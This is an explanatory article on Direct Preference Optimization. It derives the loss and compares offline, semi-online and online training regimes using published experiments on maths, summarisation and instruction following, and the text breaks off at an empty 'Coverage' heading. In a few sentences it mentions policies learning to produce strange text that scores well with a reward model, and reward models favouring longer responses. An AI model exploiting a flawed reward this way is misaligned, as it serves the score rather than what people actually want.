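# Offline and online Direct Preference Optimization, and how the pool of candidate responses affects the choice of training pairs

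## How Direct Preference Optimization works

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for which is better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning that developers had used until then to fit language models to human preferences. It has since become a standard method for doing this.

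A developer can download a dataset of comparisons that other people built from other models' responses, or can have the model write new responses during training and get those compared. If a prompt has more than two responses, someone must also choose which two form the training pair. Both choices affect how good the trained model is, largely because of the loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

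### Policies, judges and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy* and written $\pi(y|x)$. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so people work with logarithms. For example, a 40-token response with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token has a log-probability of −48.

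Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses by maximising their log-probability. Somebody has to write those responses, and people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an excellent one, so preference training uses comparisons. A *judge* picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a network that outputs a score for a response), or another language model. The result is a *preference pair*, with a chosen response $y_w$ (for "win") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "lose").

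Judges are inconsistent, so DPO needs a model of how labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the scores like this:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. With equal scores the judge's choice is a coin flip. A lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters: adding the same number to both changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO turns on this fact.

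The model is an assumption and can be wrong. For example, it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that practitioners often have no way to check whether the assumption holds for the preference dataset they are given.

### The objective DPO takes over

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method DPO set out to replace, developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs under the Bradley-Terry assumption. They then train the policy to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began:

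$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures the distance from it: sample responses from the policy, and average the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price of distance.

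The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well, or converge on a single high-scoring answer.

Sampling discrete text is not differentiable, so developers optimise this objective with reinforcement learning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between sampling from the policy and updating it on those samples. PPO uses clipping to remove the incentive for large changes in probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each against the group's average reward, so it needs no second network to estimate a baseline. Researchers usually compare DPO with these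 two methods.

The objective also has an exact solution on paper. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) \right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. The product does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum, the *partition function* $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

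$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$ to minimise. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL term matters. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If the reference policy makes two responses equally likely and their rewards are 0.2 apart, the best policy makes the higher-reward response $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.1$, but only about 1.5 times as likely at $\beta = 0.5$. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its reward.

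### Deriving the loss

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The step that Rafailov and colleagues took was to read the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, they asked for which reward a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

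The partition function is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The term cancels, leaving only log-probabilities of two known responses. Running each response through the two models gives these log-probabilities.

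$Z(x)$ can be dropped because it depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such a term to a reward function changes neither the preferences it implies nor its optimal policy.

The last step is ordinary maximum likelihood. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and choose the parameters that make the judge's labels as probable as possible. That means minimising, on average over the pairs,

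$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big)$$

where $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \, \big( \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \big)$ is the *implicit reward* of a response. It is positive for a response that training has made more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative for one that training has made less probable. Written this way, the DPO loss is the same loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, except that no separate reward model exists. There is no separate KL penalty either: as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint comes in implicitly through the reference policy.

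The derivation treats a whole response as one choice, although the model generates it token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and Park (2024) later showed in *From r to Q* that DPO can also be derived at the token level and can to some degree assign credit to individual tokens.

### One pair with numbers

Suppose a prompt has two responses. The reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48, so before training the model is more likely to write the rejected response. Partway through training, the policy gives the chosen response −46 and the rejected one −54. In this example, $\beta = 0.1$, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

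The chosen response has gained 4 in log-probability, which makes it about 55 times as likely as before, and its implicit reward is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The rejected response has lost 6, so its implicit reward is −0.6. The margin between the two rewards is 1.0, so the policy's implied probability that the judge picks the chosen response is $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.731$, and the loss is $-\log 0.731 \approx 0.313$.

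How much this pair still moves the policy depends on the gradient of the loss, the direction and size of the next adjustment to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \; \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \; \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x) \big)$$

The last bracket is the direction: up for the chosen response, down for the rejected one. The $\sigma$ in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong answer. For this pair it is $\sigma(-1.0) \approx 0.269$. Here is the same pair at four possible states of the policy:

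| State of the policy | Log-probability, chosen / rejected | Implicit reward, chosen / rejected | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 / −48 | 0 / 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Moved the wrong way | −54 / −42 | −0.4 / 0.6 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Some way into training | −46 / −54 | 0.4 / −0.6 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Late in training | −40 / −68 | 1.0 / −2.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Every pair starts with a weight of one half, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. The weight falls as the implicit rewards come to rank the pair correctly, and in the last row it is roughly a tenth of its initial value. It never reaches zero, so a pair that always carries the same label keeps raising the margin, by smaller and smaller amounts. If the judge's labels on this pair split 73 to 27, the upward and downward updates would balance at a margin of 1.0.

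The weight is also the only place where the reference policy enters the gradient. Without it, nothing ties the update to the reference policy or shrinks the update as the model learns to prefer the chosen response. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline of this kind, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarisation, the model degenerated into repeating the word "when".

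A pair is ranked correctly when the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, even if the policy is still more likely to write the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy had given the chosen response a log-probability of −60 rather than −50, and training had raised it to −56. The implicit reward is again 0.4, and the loss and the weight are the same as before, yet the policy is about seven times more likely to write the rejected response (−54) than the chosen one (−56). The loss depends on change relative to the reference policy, so a low loss does not mean that the model now tends to write the better response. The loss can be just as low when both responses have become less likely. With the original reference values, a policy at −52 for the chosen response and −60 for the rejected one has implicit rewards of −0.2 and −1.2, which is again a margin of 1.0.

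If both responses in a pair are identical, their implicit rewards are equal throughout training, so the weight stays at one half. But the bracket subtracts a gradient from itself, leaving zero, so the pair does not change the policy, whatever label the judge gives it. The same cancellation happens within ordinary pairs. If two responses open with the same sentence, the tokens of that sentence drop out of the gradient, and only the tokens after the responses diverge have any effect. Pan and colleagues note a similar result for whole datasets, where DPO lacks a learning signal if the chosen and rejected responses follow the same distribution.

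A larger $\beta$ makes the weight shrink sooner during training, while the policy is still close to the reference policy. For a margin of 1.0, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only by 2 at $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation.

### Where the pairs come from

The DPO loss uses the text of two responses, their log-probabilities under two models, and a preference label, regardless of where the responses came from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this among DPO's advantages because it allows training on responses that another model wrote. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) likewise describes DPO as accepting both datasets curated in advance and data that the policy generates.

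The original method samples two responses per prompt from the reference policy, has people label them, and trains on the resulting fixed set. Rafailov and colleagues followed this method in their most controlled experiment, but used a sentiment classifier instead of human labellers. They trained a small model, GPT-2 large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and used all six possible pairs. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier.

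Their other two experiments reused public datasets. The pairs for summarising Reddit posts came from a different, though similarly trained, model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones on about 61% of posts, compared with 57% for PPO's. The dialogue pairs came from an unknown language model, so no matching reference policy was available. The team instead fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference policy, to reduce the mismatch with the source of the data. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters, so the comparison with PPO is fairly weak evidence about larger ones.

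That repair suggests that the origin of the pairs matters in practice, even though the formula is the same wherever they come from. Pan and colleagues prove that the distributions of chosen and rejected responses shape the policy that minimises the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues caution that reducing the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to increase the expected reward of the model's responses.

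## Offline, semi-online and online DPO

The DPO loss works with pairs from any source, so developers can choose when to produce them. In *offline* DPO, all the pairs exist before training starts. In *online* DPO, the policy generates new responses at every training step, a judge labels them immediately, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. *Semi-online* DPO also uses the policy's own responses, but the copy of the model that generates them receives the latest parameters only every $s$ steps.

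### What "online" means

The word "online" conflates three questions: where the responses came from, how many times the policy has been updated since they were written, and whether the judge labels pairs during training or beforehand.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes on-policy learning from online learning. Learning is *on-policy* if the current policy wrote both responses in the pair, and *off-policy* otherwise. It is *online* if the current policy writes the responses and a judge labels them during training. The paper also divides the mismatch between data and policy into an initial shift, between the source of the dataset's responses and the policy before training, and a gradual shift, between the policy before training and the current policy. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset first, as Rafailov and colleagues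 did for dialogue, reduces the initial shift but does not affect the gradual one.

Guo and colleagues measured the initial shift by comparing the log-probabilities that GPT-2 Large assigns to its own responses and to those of PaLM 2-S, a newer Google model. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probabilities to the PaLM 2-S responses.

Some common ways of collecting data are hard to classify with one word:

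| Training data | Who wrote the responses | Age of the responses | When the judge labels them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded dataset | Other models or people | Fixed before training | Before training |
| One batch sampled from the starting policy | The policy | Zero at the first step, then one update older at each step | Before training |
| Iterative DPO | The policy | Up to one round | Between rounds |
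| Fixed chosen responses, fresh rejected ones | Someone else and the policy | Mixed | Often never |
| Old responses, labelled late | Anyone | Fixed before training | During training |
| Online DPO | The policy | Zero | During training |

A dataset sampled once from the starting policy is offline, but the first update on it is on-policy. After that update the policy has changed and the data has not, so Guo and colleagues count the method as off-policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this kind of dataset in their film-review experiment. A downloaded dataset sampled from a different model is off-policy from the first update, and the policy then changes during training as well. Two papers that each report an "offline DPO" baseline may therefore be testing different things.

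In iterative DPO, the policy trains on a whole dataset, generates new responses to the prompts, and trains again. This is semi-online DPO with a long interval. For example, with 10,000 prompts and 64 prompts per step, the interval is about 156 steps.

Developers sometimes keep a fixed set of good responses, perhaps written by experts, and pair each one with a fresh response from the policy. They can then skip the judge by assuming that the fixed response is better. Such a pair is off-policy under the definition above, because the current policy generated only one of the two responses. The assumed label becomes more likely to be wrong as the policy improves.

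A frozen reward model gives the same pair the same scores before and during training, so the timing of the labels makes no difference by itself. Responses generated during training have to be labelled then. Labelling during training can also help with responses generated beforehand, because a developer with a small labelling budget can use the current policy to decide which pairs to label.

Even when the pairs are on-policy, a frozen judge can introduce a distribution mismatch. Guo and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on older responses may have to score text unlike anything in its training data.

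### One step of online DPO

A single step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample $M$ responses to each prompt from the *generator*, a copy of the policy that a developer keeps for writing text.
3. Select two of the $M$ responses.
4. Ask the judge which of the two is better.
5. Compute the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and update the policy.
6. Copy the new parameters into the generator.

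Semi-online DPO does the copying in the last item only once every $s$ updates. The method is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline if the copying never happens ($s = \infty$).

Developers can select the training pair before or after labelling. If judging takes few resources, they usually score all $M$ responses and build the pair from the scores. If it takes many, it makes more sense to select a pair first and label only that pair. Guo and colleagues avoided this choice by sampling only two responses per prompt. Their judge was a language model, which can favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so they had it compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

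Online sampling adds a complication to the gradient. The policy's parameters now affect the loss in two ways, through the log-probabilities in the formula and through which responses the policy writes. If $\ell_\theta$ is the DPO loss on a labelled pair, the full gradient of the expected loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\theta \, \nabla_\theta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\, \pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big)\right]$$

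Guo and colleagues use only the first term and treat the sampled, labelled pair as if it were fixed data. The second term would push the policy towards generating pairs on which its loss is already low, which would reward pairs that are easy to rank rather than good responses. Without the second term, online DPO makes the same update on a given pair as offline DPO, so the regimes differ only in which pairs the policy is trained on.

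Developers must also decide whether to keep the reference policy fixed at the starting model or update it along with the generator. If they update it at every step, the policy and the reference policy are identical whenever the loss is computed. Both implicit rewards are then zero, the loss on every pair is 0.693, and the weight in the gradient is always one half. The loss therefore can't be used to measure progress, and no term pulls the policy back towards the starting model. *BPO* (2024) argues for a similar approach, in which the constraint keeps the policy near the model that generated the samples rather than near a fixed reference policy.

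### What each regime costs

| Regime | Generation | Labelling | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, downloaded pairs | None | None | None |
| Offline, pairs from the starting policy | Once per prompt, all in parallel | Once per prompt | Only before training |
| Semi-online | New responses for every batch, $s$ batches in parallel | Every batch | At each refresh |
| Online | New responses for every batch | Every batch | At every step |

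Semi-online and online runs of the same length generate the same number of responses, whatever the interval $s$, but a semi-online run can generate $s$ batches at once. Only a fixed dataset reduces the amount of generation, because the policy can train on the same pairs repeatedly.

That saving can be large. In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts, with 32 prompts per step. That comes to 48,000 rounds of sampling and labelling, whereas a fixed dataset would need 1,000.

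Guo and colleagues noticed a change in their model's behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which took about 256,000 samples. Most developers can't collect human labels for that many samples, so the judge in online DPO is nearly always a reward model, another language model or an automatic checker.

Developers of large systems work hardest to reduce waiting time. *DORA* (2026) explains that in synchronous training, a step cannot begin until all responses from the previous step are complete, so one very long response can delay the whole system. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO updates must also wait for every response in a prompt's group. A DPO update needs only two responses, which Lanchantin and colleagues say also reduces the memory needed for training. But a developer who picks the best and worst of $M$ responses still has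 to wait for all $M$.

### Online AI feedback

Before 2024, researchers were already generating new responses for DPO during training and using reward models to judge them. Guo and colleagues replaced the reward model with a language model that compares each pair directly, and called the method online AI feedback. They trained PaLM 2-XS (extra small) as the policy and used PaLM 2-L (large) as the judge. They tested the method on Reddit summaries and on two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness. The offline runs used existing preference datasets with their human labels, while the online runs used only the prompts from those datasets.

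Human raters then compared the best online model with the best offline model for each task:

| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean quality (1–5), online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |

Online training also had an advantage with IPO and SLiC, two other losses for preference pairs, winning 65% and 71% of the comparisons on summaries. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps while online DPO's kept rising, but raters saw the best version of each model, so late overfitting does not explain the advantage. The online model wrote longer responses, which raters tend to like, but it also scored higher than the offline model among responses of similar length.

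The two runs differed in their judge as well as in the freshness of their responses, and the judge mattered a great deal. On summaries, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, 47% with PaLM 2-S, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. So fresh responses with weak labels lost to old responses with human labels. Human raters saw a smaller difference in the weakest case, with mean quality scores of 3.41 for online and 3.46 for offline. On helpfulness, with the larger PaLM 2-S as the policy, online DPO won 59% of the time even with the XS judge.

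This makes the experiment good evidence for combining fresh responses with a strong judge, but much weaker evidence about the effect of fresh responses alone. Separating the two effects requires an experiment in which every run uses the same judge.

Labelling during training also lets developers change what they want without collecting new data. Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer short responses, then very short ones. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and then 40. Quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, but stayed above the 3.19 that the model scored before preference training. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises the method for reducing the judge's output to a binary preference, and proposes training on numerical rewards from the judge instead.

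### Refreshing the generator every s steps

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the experiment with the same judge throughout. They started every run from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and mainly varied $s$. Their offline run trained on responses from that starting model, so the shift began at zero and grew gradually during training. This makes it a stronger baseline than offline training on responses from unrelated models.

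One set of runs used maths problems from a public collection called NuminaMath. A program compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The training pair was a random correct response and a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a held-out part of NuminaMath and on two other sets of maths problems:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
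| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO added 6.3 points on Math500 and online DPO added 11.3. All the runs with refreshed responses scored within 1.7 points of each other. The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the order among these runs means little. Those errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem and don't include the variation between repeated training runs, which could well be larger.

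The other set of runs used 1,000 real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the pair consisted of the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring one. Two benchmarks measured the outcome, AlpacaEval (win rate, adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, each with two GPT-4 models as judges:

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
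|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The original table has the headings of its two middle columns swapped. Another table in the same paper repeats some of the scores under the right headings. With that correction, online DPO's average over the two judges is about 58% higher than offline DPO's on AlpacaEval and 44% higher on Arena-Hard, instead of the published 56.6% and 45.6%.)

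The gap between offline and online DPO is much wider here than in maths. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, offline DPO achieved about a quarter of online DPO's improvement. Semi-online training appears to do worse than online DPO in only one of the four columns, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where $s = 10$ scored 43.0 and online DPO 50.4.

In the maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the generator for semi-online and online DPO, but kept it fixed for offline DPO. Part of the maths gap may therefore come from the reference policy. The reference policy stayed fixed in all the instruction-following runs, so they are a cleaner test of freshness, and semi-online and online DPO had a large advantage over offline DPO there.

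#### How large s can be

An interval of 100 steps worked in maths but was too unstable in instruction following, where Lanchantin and colleagues settled on intervals of 5 and 10. One likely reason is the size of the dataset. In maths, 100 steps at 64 problems per step cover 6,400 of roughly 257,000 problems. In instruction following, 100 steps at 32 requests per step go through the same 1,000 requests about three times, with all responses coming from the same old generator. The instruction-following runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, compared with 0.1 in maths, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy before the updates shrink.

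The number of steps between refreshes, $s$, is only a rough measure of how stale the responses are. Staleness should depend on how far the policy moves during those steps, which also depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the data, so a value of $s$ that works in one setup may fail in another.

#### Prompts without a pair

In maths, a training pair requires one correct and one incorrect response, so Lanchantin and colleagues skip a prompt for that step if the policy's responses are all right or all wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of skipping it with $M$ independent responses is $p^M + (1-p)^M$. With eight responses, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, and about 66% for one it solves 95% of the time.

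Roughly half of the maths prompts dropped out of each batch after the generator had written the responses and the checker had scored them. GRPO loses the same prompts, since every reward equals the group's average. As an online policy improves, it starts to yield pairs for problems that used to be too hard and stops yielding them for problems it has mastered.

For prompts that do yield a pair, using more of the responses hardly changed performance. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a variant called GroupDPO, which averages the loss over every combination of a correct and an incorrect response. With three correct and five incorrect responses, that makes 15 pairs instead of one. The small effect is not very surprising, because a pair drawn at random has, on average, exactly the GroupDPO loss. Training on all the pairs therefore removes some of the noise from the updates but leaves the average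 update the same. Adding the GRPO loss to GroupDPO made no substantial difference either.

The result covers binary rewards, where every correct response counts as equally good. When rewards are graded, a rule such as pairing the best response with the worst selects different pairs than random sampling would, which changes the expected loss.

#### Entropy and length

Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is low, repeated samples are similar. In the maths runs, entropy fell steeply with both DPO and GRPO in every regime except offline.

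The stable entropy in the offline run does not show that offline training preserves variety. Entropy was measured on the generator's responses, and the offline generator is the starting model, which never changes, so its entropy would look stable whatever happened to the trained policy. Sampling from the trained offline policy would show whether variety was preserved. In the other runs entropy did fall, and a penalty on low entropy did not reliably prevent this. Entropy collapsed less on instruction following, possibly because its rewards are graded.

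Response length moved in different directions in the two tasks. At the start of maths training, the model's short responses were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so it could easily learn from the pairs to prefer shorter responses. With a fixed reference policy, online DPO tended to collapse into very short responses, and accuracy fell too. Updating the reference policy along with the generator made this collapse less likely. This is a little surprising, because a fixed reference policy is meant to prevent such drift, but it agrees with the argument in *BPO*.

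In instruction following, responses grew longer over time because the reward model tends to give longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the final version of each model by a length-adjusted reward. They also report that DPO training often diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant that stops the Adam optimiser from magnifying tiny gradients, made this less common.

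#### Training on both tasks

Online DPO on WildChat made the 8-billion-parameter model much better by the standards of AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4o, but worse at maths. It scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times its size. Its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0.

Mixing the tasks avoided the damage:

| Online DPO on | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o |
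|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| User requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Maths, then user requests | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| User requests, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

All of these runs were online, so they don't show whether offline DPO has the same side effects. The study also used only one starting model.

### Generating while training

Even with a long refresh interval, a simple implementation alternates between generating responses and training on them, which leaves some of the hardware idle. In *asynchronous* training, one group of processors generates the next batch while another trains on the previous one. The drawback is that the policy always trains on slightly old responses.

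In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) first measured how old responses could get before training suffered. They generated $N$ batches at once and then made $N$ updates, so their $N$ is the same as $s$. The first update in each cycle used fresh responses, and the last used responses that were $N - 1$ updates old. They trained Pythia 410M, a small open model, to write summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model in place of the true preferences, both to label the training data for the smaller reward model and to evaluate the results.

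PPO did best with fully fresh responses and got worse as $N$ grew, although $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ were close. Online DPO was the least affected. At $N = 64$, which left only four rounds of generation in a run of 256 updates, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. To test whether this was just because DPO sees two responses per prompt, Noukhovitch and colleagues also sampled two responses and fine-tuned on the better one. That baseline also got worse as the responses aged, so they suggest that DPO is robust because it contrasts the two responses.

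Older data did less harm to larger policies. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the $N = 64$ run ended close to the best result. Larger reward models did not have this effect. Policy size may partly explain why Lanchantin and colleagues saw no loss in maths at $s = 100$ with an 8-billion-parameter model, while small models in the summarisation experiment did clearly worse at 16 or 32.

The actual asynchronous system used responses exactly one update old. Noukhovitch and colleagues compared it with synchronous online DPO:

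| Model and task | Synchronous result | Asynchronous result | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 38% |
| Rho 1B, school maths (GSM8k) | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 41% |

The win rate is against human-written responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the Llama comparison, both runs generated text with the same fast software, so the time saved comes from processors no longer waiting for each other. Software can also affect speed, because libraries built for generating text do it much faster than libraries built for training (12 times faster in one test with a 7-billion-parameter model). On Reddit summaries, responses were generated with a training library in the synchronous run and a generation library in the asynchronous run. The asynchronous run was 25% faster with a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

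Generation and training rarely take the same amount of time, so one often has to wait for the other. When training was slower, Noukhovitch and colleagues generated four responses per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and the worst. The average reward gap within a pair roughly doubled, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many steps. When generation was slower, they made two or three updates on each batch instead of one, and the smaller models improved more per response. Both methods moved the policy further from the starting model for the same win rate.

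Noukhovitch and colleagues report that the open model Tülu 3 used their one-step method, and they cite Llama 3.1 as an example of training in rounds. By 2026, asynchronous training had spread well beyond DPO. *DORA* requires each response to come from a version of the policy at most $K$ updates old. Semi-online DPO with interval $s$ meets this requirement whenever $s - 1 \le K$.

Old responses cause more trouble for GRPO and PPO than for DPO because of how GRPO and PPO correct for age. They multiply a sample's contribution by an *importance weight*, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. If a response's log-probability has risen by 4 since it was generated, the weight for the whole response is about 55. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a few samples with huge weights come to dominate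 the updates. DPO has no importance weight, and the weight in its gradient stays between 0 and 1, so one old pair cannot dominate a batch. However, this also means that the DPO loss does not correct for the age of the responses.

Newer methods have narrowed DPO's advantage here. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when a few samples dominate, and report stable training on responses up to 128 steps old. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple method designed for old samples matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* uses another loss and reports faster training and better results than online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

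## Why training on the model's own fresh responses works better

In theory, online training should have no advantage over offline DPO if its reward model was trained on the same preference pairs. Offline DPO learns from those pairs directly, while online training learns from them through the reward model, which can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any. Sampling new responses adds none either, because no person compares them.

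Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions. RLHF fits a reward model to the judge's labels, while DPO fits the policy's implicit reward to them. If the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policies the language model can represent, both methods search the same set of reward functions for the same maximum, so with perfect optimisation they reach the same policy. This holds no matter how few training pairs there are or how little of the range of possible responses they cover.

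In practice, the two approaches give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for the offline and online runs so that only the training pairs differed. The offline run used human-labelled pairs. For the online run, they trained a reward model on those same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. This is closer to one round of iterative DPO than to fully online training. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the human pairs. Applying the online procedure to a policy that had already finished offline DPO improved it further, without any new human labels.

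Some of the earlier results are less puzzling because the feedback added information that the original pairs do not contain, either from a program that checks maths answers or from a strong language model's own knowledge. This experiment used neither source, so at least one of the ideal conditions must fail in practice, though researchers disagree about which.

### Coverage

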